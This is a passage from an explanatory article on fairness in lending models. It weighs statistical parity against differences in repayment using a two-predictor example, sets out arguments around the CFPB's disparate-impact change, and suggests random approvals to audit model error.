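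Chen and colleagues report averages for whole groups, which would miss the women with long hours in the two-predictor example. In that example, the approval rate in group 1 rises from 36% to 50% whether or not the lender uses the group label. Only a count of individual decisions shows that one method took approvals away from 6.5% of the group, while the other took them from nobody. A lender should therefore count how many people in the protected group lose an approval, as well as measure the change in the group's rate.

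If a lender makes a fixed number of loans, it can approve more people in one group only by approving fewer in the other. But a lender can also make more loans. Some opponents of the CFPB's change argued that credit, unlike college admissions, is not a competition for a limited number of places. In the two-predictor example, a lender could keep the threshold at 0.5 for group 0 and lower it to −0.5 for group 1, so that it approves 64% of each group. Nobody loses an approval, but the additional borrowers, who are 28% of group 1, repay only half the time. The lender loses money on the defaults, and the borrowers who default damage their credit records.

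Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea by applying the best existing method only to the disadvantaged group. That group kept its gains and the advantaged group lost nothing. Accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone, and the overall approval rate was only 0.01 higher on average. But the decision-maker has to know who is in the disadvantaged group, so a US lender could not do this for race or sex.

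### Whether to aim for parity

The main objection to statistical parity is that it ignores real differences in repayment. In the two-predictor example, 68% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 would repay. After the repair with the label, the lender refuses people in group 0 who have a 72% chance of repaying and approves people in group 1 who have a 51% chance. Dropping X₁ holds both groups to the same standard but ignores relevant information about everyone. An applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −0.1 has an 87% chance of repaying and is refused, while one with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0.1 has a 29% chance and is approved.

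Some supporters of the CFPB's change also object to disparate-impact liability on principle. One policy group argued that the threat of disparate-impact claims forces lenders into racial balancing, which the Supreme Court has held unconstitutional in other settings. An industry group argued that lenders already have every incentive to lend to anyone creditworthy.

The case for parity starts with doubts about the data. A lender usually observes repayment only for the people it approved, so its data lack the outcomes that would show it had wrongly rejected a group. Omitted causes can also distort the scores. For example, if the data leave out local layoffs, part-time work can look riskier than it is. Parity doesn't depend on recorded outcomes, unlike standards such as equality of odds, which assume those outcomes are correct and can't fix either problem.

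Supporters also argue that an accurate prediction can prolong an injustice when lenders use it to decide who gets credit. Rouzer cites figures showing that in 2023 lenders refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, even after accounting for credit score, income and loan size. The gap in home ownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. Loans help people buy homes and start businesses, so a refusal today can leave a family with a weaker application later.

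A lender can partly check the facts behind the first of these arguments by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its threshold and seeing whether each group repays as often as the model predicts. If women in the sample repay more often than predicted, some of the gap is a model error worth correcting. If they repay as predicted, the case for closing the gap rests on the value of wider access to credit, and the lender has to decide how many extra defaults that access is worth.

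The old effects test did not require parity either. The test was whether the lender could meet the same business need with less harm, which a model partway along the frontier may do.
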